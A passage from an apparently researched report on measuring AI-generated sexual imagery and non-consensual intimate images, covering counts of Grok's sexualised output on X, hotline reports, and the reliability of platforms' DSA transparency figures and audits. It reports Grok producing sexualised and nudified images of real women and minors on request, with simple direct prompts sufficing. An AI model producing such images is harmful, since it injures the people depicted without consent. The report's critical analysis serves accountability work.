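The definition of a sexualised image matters even more. The centre counted a photorealistic image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. Others used different definitions. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026), a researcher at the European non-profit AI Forensics, used a Google model to find people in "minimal attire" and checked 100 images by hand. Conger and colleagues used two models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection manually. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that these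 made up 85% of Grok's images.

| Count | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Oh | One day in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

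The shares differ by a factor of two, but they are compatible because they use different definitions and dates, and the Times meant its figure as a conservative minimum. All four support the conclusion that a very large part of Grok's public output was sexualised. Most of the days in Bouchaud's sample came before the surge, and the share was already about half. Someone tracking only the share would therefore have noticed little change while the total grew fourteenfold.

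The counts of children agree less well. Bouchaud's manual check found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire among 20,000, compared with the centre's 101 in a sample of the same size. Apparent age is hard to judge, and the two studies used different definitions and covered different days, so the estimate of 23,000 is much less certain than the estimate of 3 million.

None of these four counts measured consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate didn't analyse the prompts or the original photographs, so it acknowledges that it can't tell how many images lacked consent or altered pictures that were already sexualised. Some later accounts dropped the centre's qualifications. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* calls the 3 million images "explicit", although the centre's definition includes swimwear.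 Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the centre's figure was a central estimate, not a minimum, and some of the images may fall outside the legal definition.

Other evidence suggests that much of the material was non-consensual. Bouchaud found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post, though some came from people who only wanted a question answered. The Guardian reported that nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. That share can't be applied to the 3 million sexualised results, because the 500 posts were requests.

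The counts also cover images, not views, so they can't show how many people saw the images. The 65% figure is a share of Grok's output, so it measures how people used one tool, not how common such images were on X as a whole.

### After the restrictions

Around 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. DW quotes a further promise to block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

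When AI Forensics repeated its count for *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Conger and colleagues report that the subscriber limit also significantly reduced the total number of images. Public images of this kind therefore became less common, but it is harder to say which measure caused the drop in their share. The share had already fallen by the time X announced its second measure, the block, though X may have switched the block on before announcing it. The users had also changed. Verified accounts made 22% of the images before the subscriber limit and virtually all of them afterwards, and they may have asked for different things.

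The restrictions did not cover Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) also reports this finding. The finding is good evidence that the capability remained. But most use of the website and app is private, so outsiders don't know the total and can't scale up from 2,000 conversations as they could from a random sample of public posts.

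Later checks are of the same kind. According to NewsX, NBC News found dozens of sexualised images made with Grok on X within a month in spring 2026. In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok had still enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material, and the New York Times found in an experiment that users were sharing such material on X, including items that authorities had already flagged (both described in *X continues to host CSAM content*, Hutchinson, 2026). These findings show that the abuse continued but not how much remained, because reporters who find dozens of images by searching don't know how many they missed.

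X and xAI have answered mostly in general terms. In January, X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither company responded to the Times about the newspaper's estimate, and xAI sent Reuters its stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies". X gave a fuller response in November, after Oregon and Virginia sued over the images. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes X's statement that people who misused Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that the company "acted promptly" to tighten them. AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough, though it studied Grok's public account on X. None of the replies quoted in this coverage includes a count by X.

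X could produce a much better estimate of how many images showed somebody other than the requester and how many people saw them, because it should have the prompts, the original photographs and the number of views. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December, according to Vergnolle, who also found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA had assessed Grok. Independent researchers who study X risk being sued or blocked. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X, and although a court dismissed the case, an appeal was pending in January. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research on such images by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

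### Asking the people affected

Surveys can capture abuse that never appears in public feeds, including images shared in private chats. Harlan and colleagues cite data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) indicating that more than 2.3 million American women, a little under 2% of adult women, have had intimate images shared without their consent. One in ten women had experienced some form of sexual violence involving technology in the past year. The CDC figures don't separate real images from synthetic ones, so they indicate how common NCII is overall but not how common deepfakes are.

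A survey's estimate of how many people have been targeted depends on its wording. If it asks "Has anyone shared an intimate image of you without your consent?", respondents have to decide whether a fake counts. Adding "real or fake" would include deepfakes but not separate them from real images. A useful survey would ask about the two separately and distinguish making an image from sharing it, since some nudified pictures may never leave the maker's phone. It would also need a large sample. If 1% of people have been targeted, a survey of 1,000 will find about ten, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

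The CDC's 2% and Meta's 0.07–0.08% can both be right because they measure different things. The survey counts people and covers every site and messaging app, while Meta counts views on one service and includes all nudity, most of which probably has nothing to do with NCII. A survey also misses people who don't know an image of them exists and those who prefer not to tell an interviewer. The two figures can even move in opposite directions. If nudify services lead more people to make pictures that only a few classmates see, the number of victims will rise while the share of views hardly changes.

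### Reports to hotlines

In the US, online services must by law report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, the country's main hotline for such cases, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Eight companies filed more than 17 million reports in 2025, or 81% of the total, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, so a change at one of them can move the national figure.

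Amazon told Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that in 2025 it had detected and reported 1,098,047 instances of possible child sexual abuse material while scanning public web data it planned to use to train AI. After human review, Amazon concluded that 99.6% of the reports were false positives and confirmed 4,376, according to the committee. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes an NCMEC official who called the volume "really an outlier".

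Hundreds of thousands of these reports were also counted as having a generative AI component. The CyberTipline form has a "Generative AI" checkbox, and Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies mean different things when they tick it. Amazon was scanning training data for known images, so even a confirmed match was not necessarily AI-generated. Treating the total as a count of synthetic abuse would therefore be badly misleading.

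Changes in reporting practice can also lower or raise the number of reports. Amazon now has people confirm detections from the public web before it reports them. If only about 0.4% are confirmed, as in 2025, its reports will fall by more than 99% even if the amount of abuse on the web stays the same. xAI resubmitted reports on 28,255 users by January 2026 after NCMEC asked for more detail, so a tally of submissions would count those users twice.

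Outsiders could more easily recognise a real rise in abuse if NCMEC published the number of distinct, confirmed synthetic images from companies whose scanning and reporting had not changed. They have even less data on the abuse of adults. The duty to report to the CyberTipline covers only the exploitation of children, and Harlan and colleagues note that the Take It Down Act doesn't require platforms to include NCII in their transparency reports.

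## What do platforms publish about their own tools?

The DSA requires much more of very large platforms. They must publish totals twice a year and send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Both cover every kind of moderation, from spam to terrorism, so outsiders have to separate out the data on synthetic media where they can.

### The half-yearly reports

Article 15 of the DSA makes online services report on their moderation at least once a year. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reports must include the number of items taken down and the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Very large platforms must report every six months, and Article 42 also requires them to give accuracy figures for each official EU language.

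Early reports differed so much in format and categories that platforms were hard to compare. Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 therefore introduced a common template, starting with data from July 2025. Platforms published their first reports in this format in February 2026 and the second round in August. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), one of the first, consists of eleven files on subjects such as user notices, appeals, staff and automated tools. In the file on automated tools, platforms enter accuracy, precision and recall, and they explain their methods in a separate text file. The template thus fills a gap that Wei and colleagues criticised in the DSA, which never defines accuracy.

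In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first round of figures from eight large social media platforms. The table shows what four of them entered, and the last column is calculated from those entries.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
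| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| YouTube, user posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |

The calculation works because misses and wrong flags together make up all of a tool's errors. With A for accuracy, P for precision and R for recall, and assuming that all three come from the same test:

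share that broke the rules = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P)

TikTok's result implies that 96% of the items in the test broke the rules, although the service removes only about 0.5% of uploaded videos. TikTok probably tested its tools almost entirely on content it had already acted against. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review and that 97.6% of those automated decisions were correct. TikTok entered these numbers as recall and precision. If the only misses are the 6.2% of violating content that people handled, and the test includes no legitimate posts that the tools correctly left alone, accuracy works out at 91.7%, almost exactly TikTok's entry.

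On this reading, TikTok's recall is the share of known abuse that its automated tools handled. A deepfake that neither the tools nor the moderators found would not count as a miss.

Facebook's figures look more like they come from a test on ordinary posts, where abuse is rare. If so, its automated tools missed nearly half of the rule-breaking content even though their accuracy rounded to 100%. Ranking the two platforms by recall would make Facebook's tools look far worse than TikTok's, but Facebook may just have counted more of its misses.

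YouTube's entry for user posts is harder to explain. A recall of 0.15% means the tools caught three out of every 2,000 violations. A tool that never acted would have had the same accuracy, 98.9%. The entry may be a mistake, or YouTube may have defined automated removal very narrowly. Trujillo and colleagues note that YouTube gave ranges instead of averages in this part of its report, so the exact value deserves little weight.

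A change in method can also look like a change in performance. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, before the template applied. The rate fell to 91.8% in the next report, probably because the definition changed rather than because the tools got worse.

X says in its *DSA Transparency Report* that people check before launch whether a new automated rule is precise enough. Such a check can measure precision but not recall.

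None of these figures is specific to synthetic media. Platforms report one overall set of values and, if they follow the instructions, one for each language. Facebook's 52% could combine a very high recall for spam with a very low one for sexual deepfakes, or the reverse.

The reports also lack a denominator. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a comparison of the same eight platforms' reports by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, points out that platforms don't report how much content users share. It is also unclear whether a comment counts as an item of content in the same way as a video. Across the eight platforms, about 240 million decisions in six months fell into vague "other" categories.

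Totals can change enormously for administrative reasons. Under the new template, Snapchat's count of notices about the sexual exploitation of minors fell from 50,000 a month to about 100, which the centre attributes to a new way of reporting. TikTok's reported removals rose from 27.8 million in the first half of 2025 to about 104 million in the first half of 2026 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). Changes in what TikTok counts probably explain much of this near-fourfold rise.

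### A record of every decision

Article 17 of the DSA requires platforms to send users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a post. Article 24(5) also requires online platforms to send each statement, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened to the public in September 2023.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a statement must contain. The platform must say what it did, such as removing or demoting the post, and whether it acted on a notice or on its own initiative. It must also say whether automated tools found the post or made the decision, and which law or term of service the post broke. In January 2024 the Commission's form had 33 fields, only eight of them always mandatory.

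The database leaves out the post itself for privacy reasons. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) explain in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that outsiders therefore rely mainly on the category the platform chose from a list of seventeen. These categories overlap. A platform could accurately file a sexual deepfake under either "cyber violence" or "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which has its own subcategories for nudity and adult sexual material. The form includes an optional keyword for non-consensual deepfakes, but platforms leave most optional fields empty.

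In the earlier example, a man posted a nudified picture of a former classmate, and the platform removed it six days later. The platform would then have filed a statement, perhaps recording that it removed an image for breaking its rules on nudity. The statement would include the dates of the post and the decision, so an outsider could work out how long the picture had been up. But it would not have to mention AI or the lack of consent. If the platform had never found the picture, it would not have filed a statement.

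### 153 million statements about synthetic media

One mandatory field records the type of content, and its options include "synthetic media" as well as text, image, video and others. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, filtered the database for synthetic media and found 153,138,573 statements between 25 September 2023 and 28 April 2026. Facebook filed about 118.3 million of them and Instagram 31.4 million, together 98% of the total. X came next with 2.7 million, followed by Threads with 0.7 million.

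About 129.8 million statements, or 85%, recorded removals, and 19.1 million recorded demotions, where the platform shows a post to fewer people. Only about 1.4 million, just under 1%, recorded a label. Platforms said they acted on their own initiative in 98% of the statements, and in very few did they cite reports from users or from trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations whose notices get priority.

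These data don't show that AI-generated abuse is extremely common on Facebook or that Meta's tools are good at finding it. Sekwenz warns that the counts don't measure prevalence or establish that a platform restricted a post because it was synthetic. If Facebook removed an AI-generated picture of a handbag from a spam post, its statement about the removal could fall into the same count as one about a sexual deepfake. Several statements may also concern copies of the same picture.

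The database contains only posts that platforms acted on, so, like Meta's count of nudify ads, it doesn't show how much they missed. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the 130 million removals were mistakes, because they can't see the posts.

The distribution across platforms mostly reflects how they fill in the form. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) explain in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* that each platform chooses the type itself and can pick only one per item, so it may file an AI-generated video as "video" or as "synthetic media". Trujillo and colleagues examined all 630 million statements that the eight social media platforms filed in the second half of 2025. TikTok filed 169 million of these and never used "synthetic media". Pinterest filed everything as "other", nearly always with the description "Pin".

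X, by contrast, labelled 99.8% of its statements "synthetic media" in the database's first two months, and was still labelling almost all of its 218,000 statements that way in the second half of 2025. Those included statements about posts it had restricted for violence or pornography, and it is very unlikely that nearly all of the posts were AI-generated. X seems to use the label as a default, so its 2.7 million statements are close to worthless as a count of synthetic media.

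X also affects the other totals because it files statements only about illegal content that somebody reported, so none of its statements should count as the platform's own initiative. Subtracting the own-initiative statements and the small group of other notifications from Sekwenz's total leaves about 2.7 million, the same as X's entire contribution. The 98% therefore essentially describes Meta.

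The number of labels is also misleading, because platforms must file a statement when they remove a post or restrict access to it, and a notice that merely tells viewers a video is AI-generated arguably does neither. TikTok (2025) reported that it had automatically labelled about 5.5 million AI-generated videos and that creators had labelled another 8.7 million. None of these labels appears among the 1.4 million in Sekwenz's snapshot. The database's counts therefore don't show whether platforms rely more on removals or on labels.

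TikTok's announcement is more informative about synthetic media than its 169 million statements, but it has a similar weakness. TikTok reported under the heading "clearer labels, fewer takedowns" that removals of AI-generated content that broke its rules fell by 53% to under 25,000, and that views of the removed content fell by 47%. Fewer removals do not necessarily mean less abuse, because a label may now satisfy a rule that used to require removal.

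### The proactive rate

Many companies highlight a figure called the proactive rate:

proactive rate = items the platform found before anyone reported them / all items it removed

TikTok's worldwide rate was 99.1% for October to December 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. ITWeb gives 99.9% for South Africa. The numerator and denominator both exclude abusive posts that stayed up, so the rate doesn't measure how much of the abuse on its service TikTok finds.

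Suppose a platform removes 1,000 sexual deepfakes. It found 990 of them itself and 10 through reports, so its proactive rate is 99%. If people posted 1,100 deepfakes in total, the platform removed 91% of them. If they posted 50,000, it removed 2%, and its proactive rate is still 99%.

The rate can improve when a platform gets worse at handling abuse. Suppose its tools find 900 deepfakes and users report another 100, giving a rate of 90%. The platform then makes its reporting form harder to find, and users report only 10. The tools haven't changed and 90 more deepfakes stay up, but the rate rises to 98.9%. This matters particularly for NCII, where the person shown may not know the picture exists or may find it too painful to report.

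The proactive rate measures how the platform learned about the abuse it removed, and it should come with an estimate of how much abuse remained. It still has some use, because a victim has to discover an image before reporting it, and a platform that finds more images first can spare people some of that burden. TikTok removed 93.4% of the videos in its worldwide count within 24 hours of posting, but that percentage also leaves out videos it never found.

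A more useful number in the same quarterly report is the share of removed videos that TikTok put back after further review, which was 4.8% (about 8.4 million of about 175 million). This is a rough minimum for its rate of wrongful removals, since some people never appeal when TikTok wrongly removes their videos.

### What Facebook's leaked estimates showed

In 2021, Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found more than 97% before users reported it. That October, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had disclosed. In one document, from March 2021, Facebook's researchers estimated that its automated systems removed posts accounting for 3–5% of the views of hate speech on the platform. For violence and incitement, the estimate was 0.6%. In 2019, a senior engineer had put the figure for hate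 speech at 2% and doubted that it would rise above 10–20% in the near future.

The public and internal figures are consistent, because the proactive rate leaves out everything Facebook failed to remove. The internal estimate differs from recall as defined earlier, because it weighted posts by views and covered only automated removal. But those differences are small compared with the gap between 97% and 5%.

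Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied that it was wrong to focus on removals, because Facebook also demoted posts that its systems flagged as possible violations. He argued that prevalence was the better measure. Prevalence was 0.05% of views and had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters.

This reply is partly convincing. A demoted post that hardly anyone sees does less damage, and a count of removals leaves that out. Prevalence is also a much better measure than the proactive rate, because it includes content the tools missed. However, low prevalence can mean that few people post hate speech, so it doesn't show how much of it the tools catch. Facebook's internal estimates came much closer to measuring this, but outsiders learned of them only through a leak.

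Nothing comparable has emerged for deepfakes. Meta has since started publishing a measure of mistakes called "enforcement precision", which it introduced in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta says it uses the measure to track its promise to allow more speech, which also led it to use automated systems more selectively. Using them more selectively usually lowers recall, so readers need to consider the precision figure alongside the recall figure in Meta's EU report, ideally for the same policy area and period.

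### Germany, the UK and Australia

Germany had tried mandatory reporting before the DSA. From 2018, its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) made large social networks publish half-yearly figures on complaints about content that broke certain criminal laws. They had to state how many complaints led to removal and whether the removal took up to 24 hours, 48 hours, a week or longer. The DSA replaced most of the law in 2024.

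The first NetzDG reports showed how much complaint figures depend on the complaint form. For the first half of 2018, YouTube reported complaints about roughly 215,000 items, Twitter roughly 265,000 and Facebook 1,704. Facebook had put its NetzDG form where users had trouble finding it and counted only complaints that came through it. Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million in 2019 for incomplete reporting. NetzDG had no category for synthetic media, so platforms would have counted a sexual deepfake under an offence such as defamation or the violation of intimate privacy, together with real photographs and written insults.

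The UK's Online Safety Act is more flexible. Ofcom, the regulator, sends the largest services an annual notice specifying what their transparency reports must include. It can ask how common illegal content is on a service and how many users are likely to have encountered it. The answers would provide the denominators missing from the EU template, and Ofcom could request them separately for intimate images or AI-generated material. But Ofcom has postponed its register of the services that must report, originally planned for summer 2025, to July 2026.

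Australia's eSafety Commissioner has obtained more specific answers by sending companies legally binding questions about particular harms. X told the regulator that its proactive detection rate for child sexual exploitation material fell from 90% to 75% in the three months after Elon Musk bought the company, though it said the rate later recovered. The regulator also fined X A$610,500 for leaving some questions unanswered or giving incomplete answers.

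These notices have also produced a few figures on synthetic abuse. Google disclosed that between April 2023 and February 2024 it received 258 user reports worldwide about suspected AI-generated terrorist or extremist material made with Gemini, its AI model, and 86 about suspected AI-generated child abuse material. It used hash matching to find child abuse material made with Gemini, but not extremist material. That disclosure identifies a specific gap in Google's tools, which most transparency reports don't do. However, the two figures count only complaints, and Google didn't state how many it had confirmed. Users could also report only what they had come across.

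In July 2024, eSafety ordered eight services, including Apple, Google, Meta and Snap, to report every six months for two years on how they deal with child sexual abuse, including AI-generated material where relevant. Repeating the same questions makes changes in a company's tools easier to spot. But because the orders are about the abuse of children, they don't produce similar reports on sexual deepfakes of adults.

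## Can outsiders check the published figures?

The same moderation work at very large platforms appears in half-yearly reports, the EU database of individual decisions, yearly risk assessments and audits. Outsiders can't see the posts behind these records, but they can check whether the records agree. They can also compare a platform's stated error rate with the number of mistakes it has already admitted.

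### Comparing a platform's own documents

In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) compared all 353 million records that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days against the platforms' own reports from about the same time. X reported around 2.05 million actions against posts and accounts in 54 days, but filed only 466,000 records in the 100 days. It also reported using automated tools for 74% of its actions on accounts, but marked every record as involving no automation. TikTok reported that it removed 45% of violating posts automatically, but the share in its records was 95%. Meta reported that 94% of its content removals on Facebook and 98% on Instagram were automatic, but it marked no records as fully automated.

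Some of these mismatches may have innocent explanations. Meta may have counted decisions as partly automated because it has people check how accurate its systems are. Snapchat cited "trusted flaggers" in a few hundred records before any regulator had appointed one, probably because it already ran its own programme under that name.

The EU's common template should have made the two sets of figures easier to reconcile. Trujillo and colleagues repeated the comparison for the second half of 2025, the first period the template covered. The table shows how many actions platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their rules.

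| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the half-yearly report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, user posts | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Meta's totals in the database and in its report agree to within about 7%. If YouTube's report is right, the database is missing more than 99% of its actions on user posts. For ads, YouTube's totals almost match, at 49.0 and 48.3 million. Snapchat's report has the lower figure, with about 3,000 actions that followed ordinary notices of illegal content, while the company filed 1.76 million records of such actions in the database. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams handle the two kinds of reporting.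 The researchers gave X the lowest possible score for its database records and nearly the highest for its reports.

Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, examined only Instagram but used more of its documents. They checked whether the totals within each report add up, whether different documents are consistent with each other, and whether the figures can be compared over time.

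In Instagram's first report, the named categories cover only 4.9 million of 76.3 million removals. Much of the remaining 94% was probably spam, which the second report listed separately and which made up most of that report's removals. Total removals then fell to 6.8 million by the fourth report, and Instagram didn't explain why.

The reports and the database also differ on closed accounts. For two consecutive half-years, the database held 11.7 million fewer account closures than Instagram had reported. In the next half-year, it held 5.3 million more. Late filing could explain the surplus, but 5.3 million is less than half of the earlier shortfall. Different definitions may explain some of the rest, since Instagram wrote of account "terminations" in its reports and "restrictions" in the database. Meta also acknowledges in its *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) that it could not always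 separate Instagram's data from that of its other services.

Risk assessments are even harder to compare, whether with removal figures or with each other. Sekwenz and colleagues found that Instagram's assessment covers gender-based violence and election interference but doesn't connect these risks to numbers of removals. Instagram's reports have no category for election interference. Regulators have given no guidance on the method, according to *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), so each platform uses its own, except Facebook and Instagram, which share one. An outsider can't trace sexual deepfakes from the stated risk, through the tool meant to reduce it, to the images removed.

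These comparisons take little effort, and they reveal unreliable figures. But they test only a platform's record-keeping, so a platform could pass all of them and still miss most sexual deepfakes.

### What appeals and user reports can prove

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, propose a check that concerns the quality of decisions. All three work at Meta. Their paper is theoretical and includes no results from any platform.

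Suppose a platform declares that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts. Users appeal, and the platform reviews the same evidence again and restores 47,000 posts. By restoring them, it admits that removing them was a mistake, so at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. Outsiders can work this out without sampling or reviewing any posts.

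Some restorations may not be real admissions. A reviewer may have restored a post by mistake or out of goodwill. With D for removals, R for reversals, b for the permitted error rate and ε for the share of reversals that were not genuine, the platform has missed its target if:

(1 − ε) × R / D > b

In the example, the conclusion holds unless ε is above 1 − 30,000/47,000, or 36.2%. To dispute this, the platform would have to argue that it should have rejected more than a third of the appeals it granted.

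Appeals can't be used to estimate the total number of wrongful removals, because the people who appeal are not typical, but they do establish a minimum. If only one wronged user in ten appeals successfully, the true number is much higher than 47,000, and it can't be lower. Nobody has to wait for all the appeals to arrive, either. Once the platform has granted a little over 30,000, it has missed the target, because later appeals can only add to the count.

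User reports similarly set a minimum for the abuse that the tools missed. Suppose the platform left up 140,000 posts that users then reported, and it agreed that they broke the rules. Even if all one million removals were correct, the platform caught only a million of at least 1,140,000 violations, so its recall was at most 87.7%. Subtracting the 47,000 wrongful removals lowers that maximum to 87.2%. The platform would therefore have fallen short of a 95% recall target unless it could show that at least 62% of the misses it had confirmed were not misses after all.

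Both results depend on some conditions:

- Every reversal must belong to one of the million removals, and count only once. Dividing the appeals granted in March by the removals made in March mixes different posts.
- The second reviewer must have used the same evidence, rules and standard as the first.
- The platform must have fixed the target before it knew the results, and the target must apply to this particular set of removals.
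- For the recall ceiling, the million must include every correct removal of that kind of abuse, whichever tool or team made it. Leaving some out makes recall look worse than it was.

The condition about evidence would exclude many wrongful removals of intimate images from the minimum. If an adult performer gets a picture restored by sending proof of consent, the reversal doesn't count, because the reviewer had evidence that the first decision-maker lacked. "Wrong" also always means wrong under the platform's own rules. If the first and second reviewers misread a rule in the same way, the check won't reveal it.

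When published figures appear to show a missed target, Agarwal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the figures cover different sets of posts. For example, TikTok's worldwide restoration rate of 4.8% and the 97.6% precision in its EU report can both be true, even though the restoration rate seems to limit precision to 95.2%. The worldwide figure covers three months and all kinds of removals, while the EU figure covers six months and only automated decisions.

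### Why a clean result proves nothing

Suppose 100,000 of the million removals were wrong, but few people appealed and the platform restored only 10,000 posts. The admitted error rate would be 1%, within the 3% target, although the true rate was 10%. Rejecting more appeals would lower the admitted rate further. In some cases, the check could never have found a problem. If users can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals can't exceed 2%, so the platform will meet the target however bad its decisions are. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to call such a result "uninformative", so that nobody mistakes it for a pass.

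Confirmed reports can understate the amount of abuse even more. Reuters reviewed internal Meta documents for a story reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to one from 2023, Facebook and Instagram users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers who had messaged them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. At most 4,000 a week could therefore have counted as confirmed misses. Meta's safety staff hoped to reduce the share ignored or wrongly rejected to 75%. That would have raised that maximum to 25,000 a week with the same amount of fraud, so a rise in confirmed misses can mean that a platform is handling reports better.

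As an internal quality review, a platform could have experts check a random sample of removals, calculate the highest plausible number of wrongful ones, and raise an alarm if reversals exceed it. Agarwal and colleagues show why this doesn't test the quality of moderation. If decisions get worse and the sample is sound, the upper limit rises along with the number of mistakes, so reversals stay below it. An alarm almost always means that the sample was bad or that somebody miscounted the reversals. It is still useful to outsiders, because it means they can't trust the published precision.

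### What platforms would have to publish

The EU template doesn't specify what evidence platforms should use to calculate precision and recall. A platform could define accuracy as the share of its decisions that were not overturned on appeal. In the example, it would then report 95.3%, and the appeals record would confirm that figure because the figure is calculated from it. The platform could raise the figure by rejecting more appeals. Before the template applied, according to Sekwenz and colleagues, Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok reported an accuracy of 98.6%. Readers could easily mistake these for the same kind of measure.

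The DSA also doesn't require a platform to declare a target in advance. Platforms report what happened, but if a platform hasn't declared a target, outsiders can't use the 47,000 reversals to show that it missed one.

Agarwal and colleagues set out the least a platform would need to publish for others to run the check:

- the exact set of decisions covered, including the type of abuse, country, language, part of the service, tool and dates
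- how many decisions there were, and how many of them users could appeal
- how many of those same decisions the platform reversed, and how many misses it confirmed
- the target, when the platform set it, whether it did so independently of the appeals, and whether it applies to these decisions or is a long-run aim
- whether each accuracy figure comes from a sample, from appeals or from mere assertion
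- what share of reversals and confirmed misses the platform assumes were not genuine, and how large that share would have to be to overturn a finding
- the point, fixed in advance, at which too few decisions are open to appeal for the check to work, and how close this set comes to it
- the result: a finding, no finding, or uninformative

They argue that platforms already hold these numbers and that the target is the main new demand. For sexual deepfakes, the first item would also be new, since platforms don't publish accuracy figures by type of abuse.

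A platform that has to publish a target will be tempted to choose an easy one. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring platforms to publish the same target their managers use internally, along with the reason for any change. They add that a lax target would visibly increase the number of results marked uninformative. These checks help only if someone outside the company sets the other terms, such as which posts the target covers. Otherwise, a platform could keep a strict target but apply it to fewer posts.

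### The yearly audits

Auditors can see records that outsiders cannot. Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The platform picks the audit firm. The firm must not have sold it related services in the previous year, must not audit it for more than ten years running, and must not tie its fee to the result. For each legal duty, the firm gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* notes that each platform publishes its own audit report.

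KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the audits of 23 platforms and search engines. KPMG carries out such audits, so it has a stake in how useful they look. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the adult site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open.

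Nineteen of the 23 overall opinions were negative, but a single failed duty is generally enough to make an overall opinion negative. Of the verdicts on individual duties, 79% were positive and only 6% were negative, down from 11% the year before. Neither count measures how much abuse the tools catch. Stripchat's auditor found it in compliance with the DSA, but that doesn't establish that the site can recognise a sexual deepfake.

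Auditors give no separate verdict on synthetic media. The closest is their verdict on Article 35, which requires platforms to reduce the risks they have identified and lists clear marking of deepfakes as one possible measure. Of the Article 35 verdicts, 30% were positive, 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative. In 17% of cases, the auditors couldn't reach a conclusion. KPMG mentions AI as a focus of the 2025 audit round, but its summary describes no tests of deepfake detectors or AI labels. KPMG also notes that platforms still fail to tie their measures to measurable controls. A platform may therefore list a detector among its safeguards without giving the auditor a figure to check.

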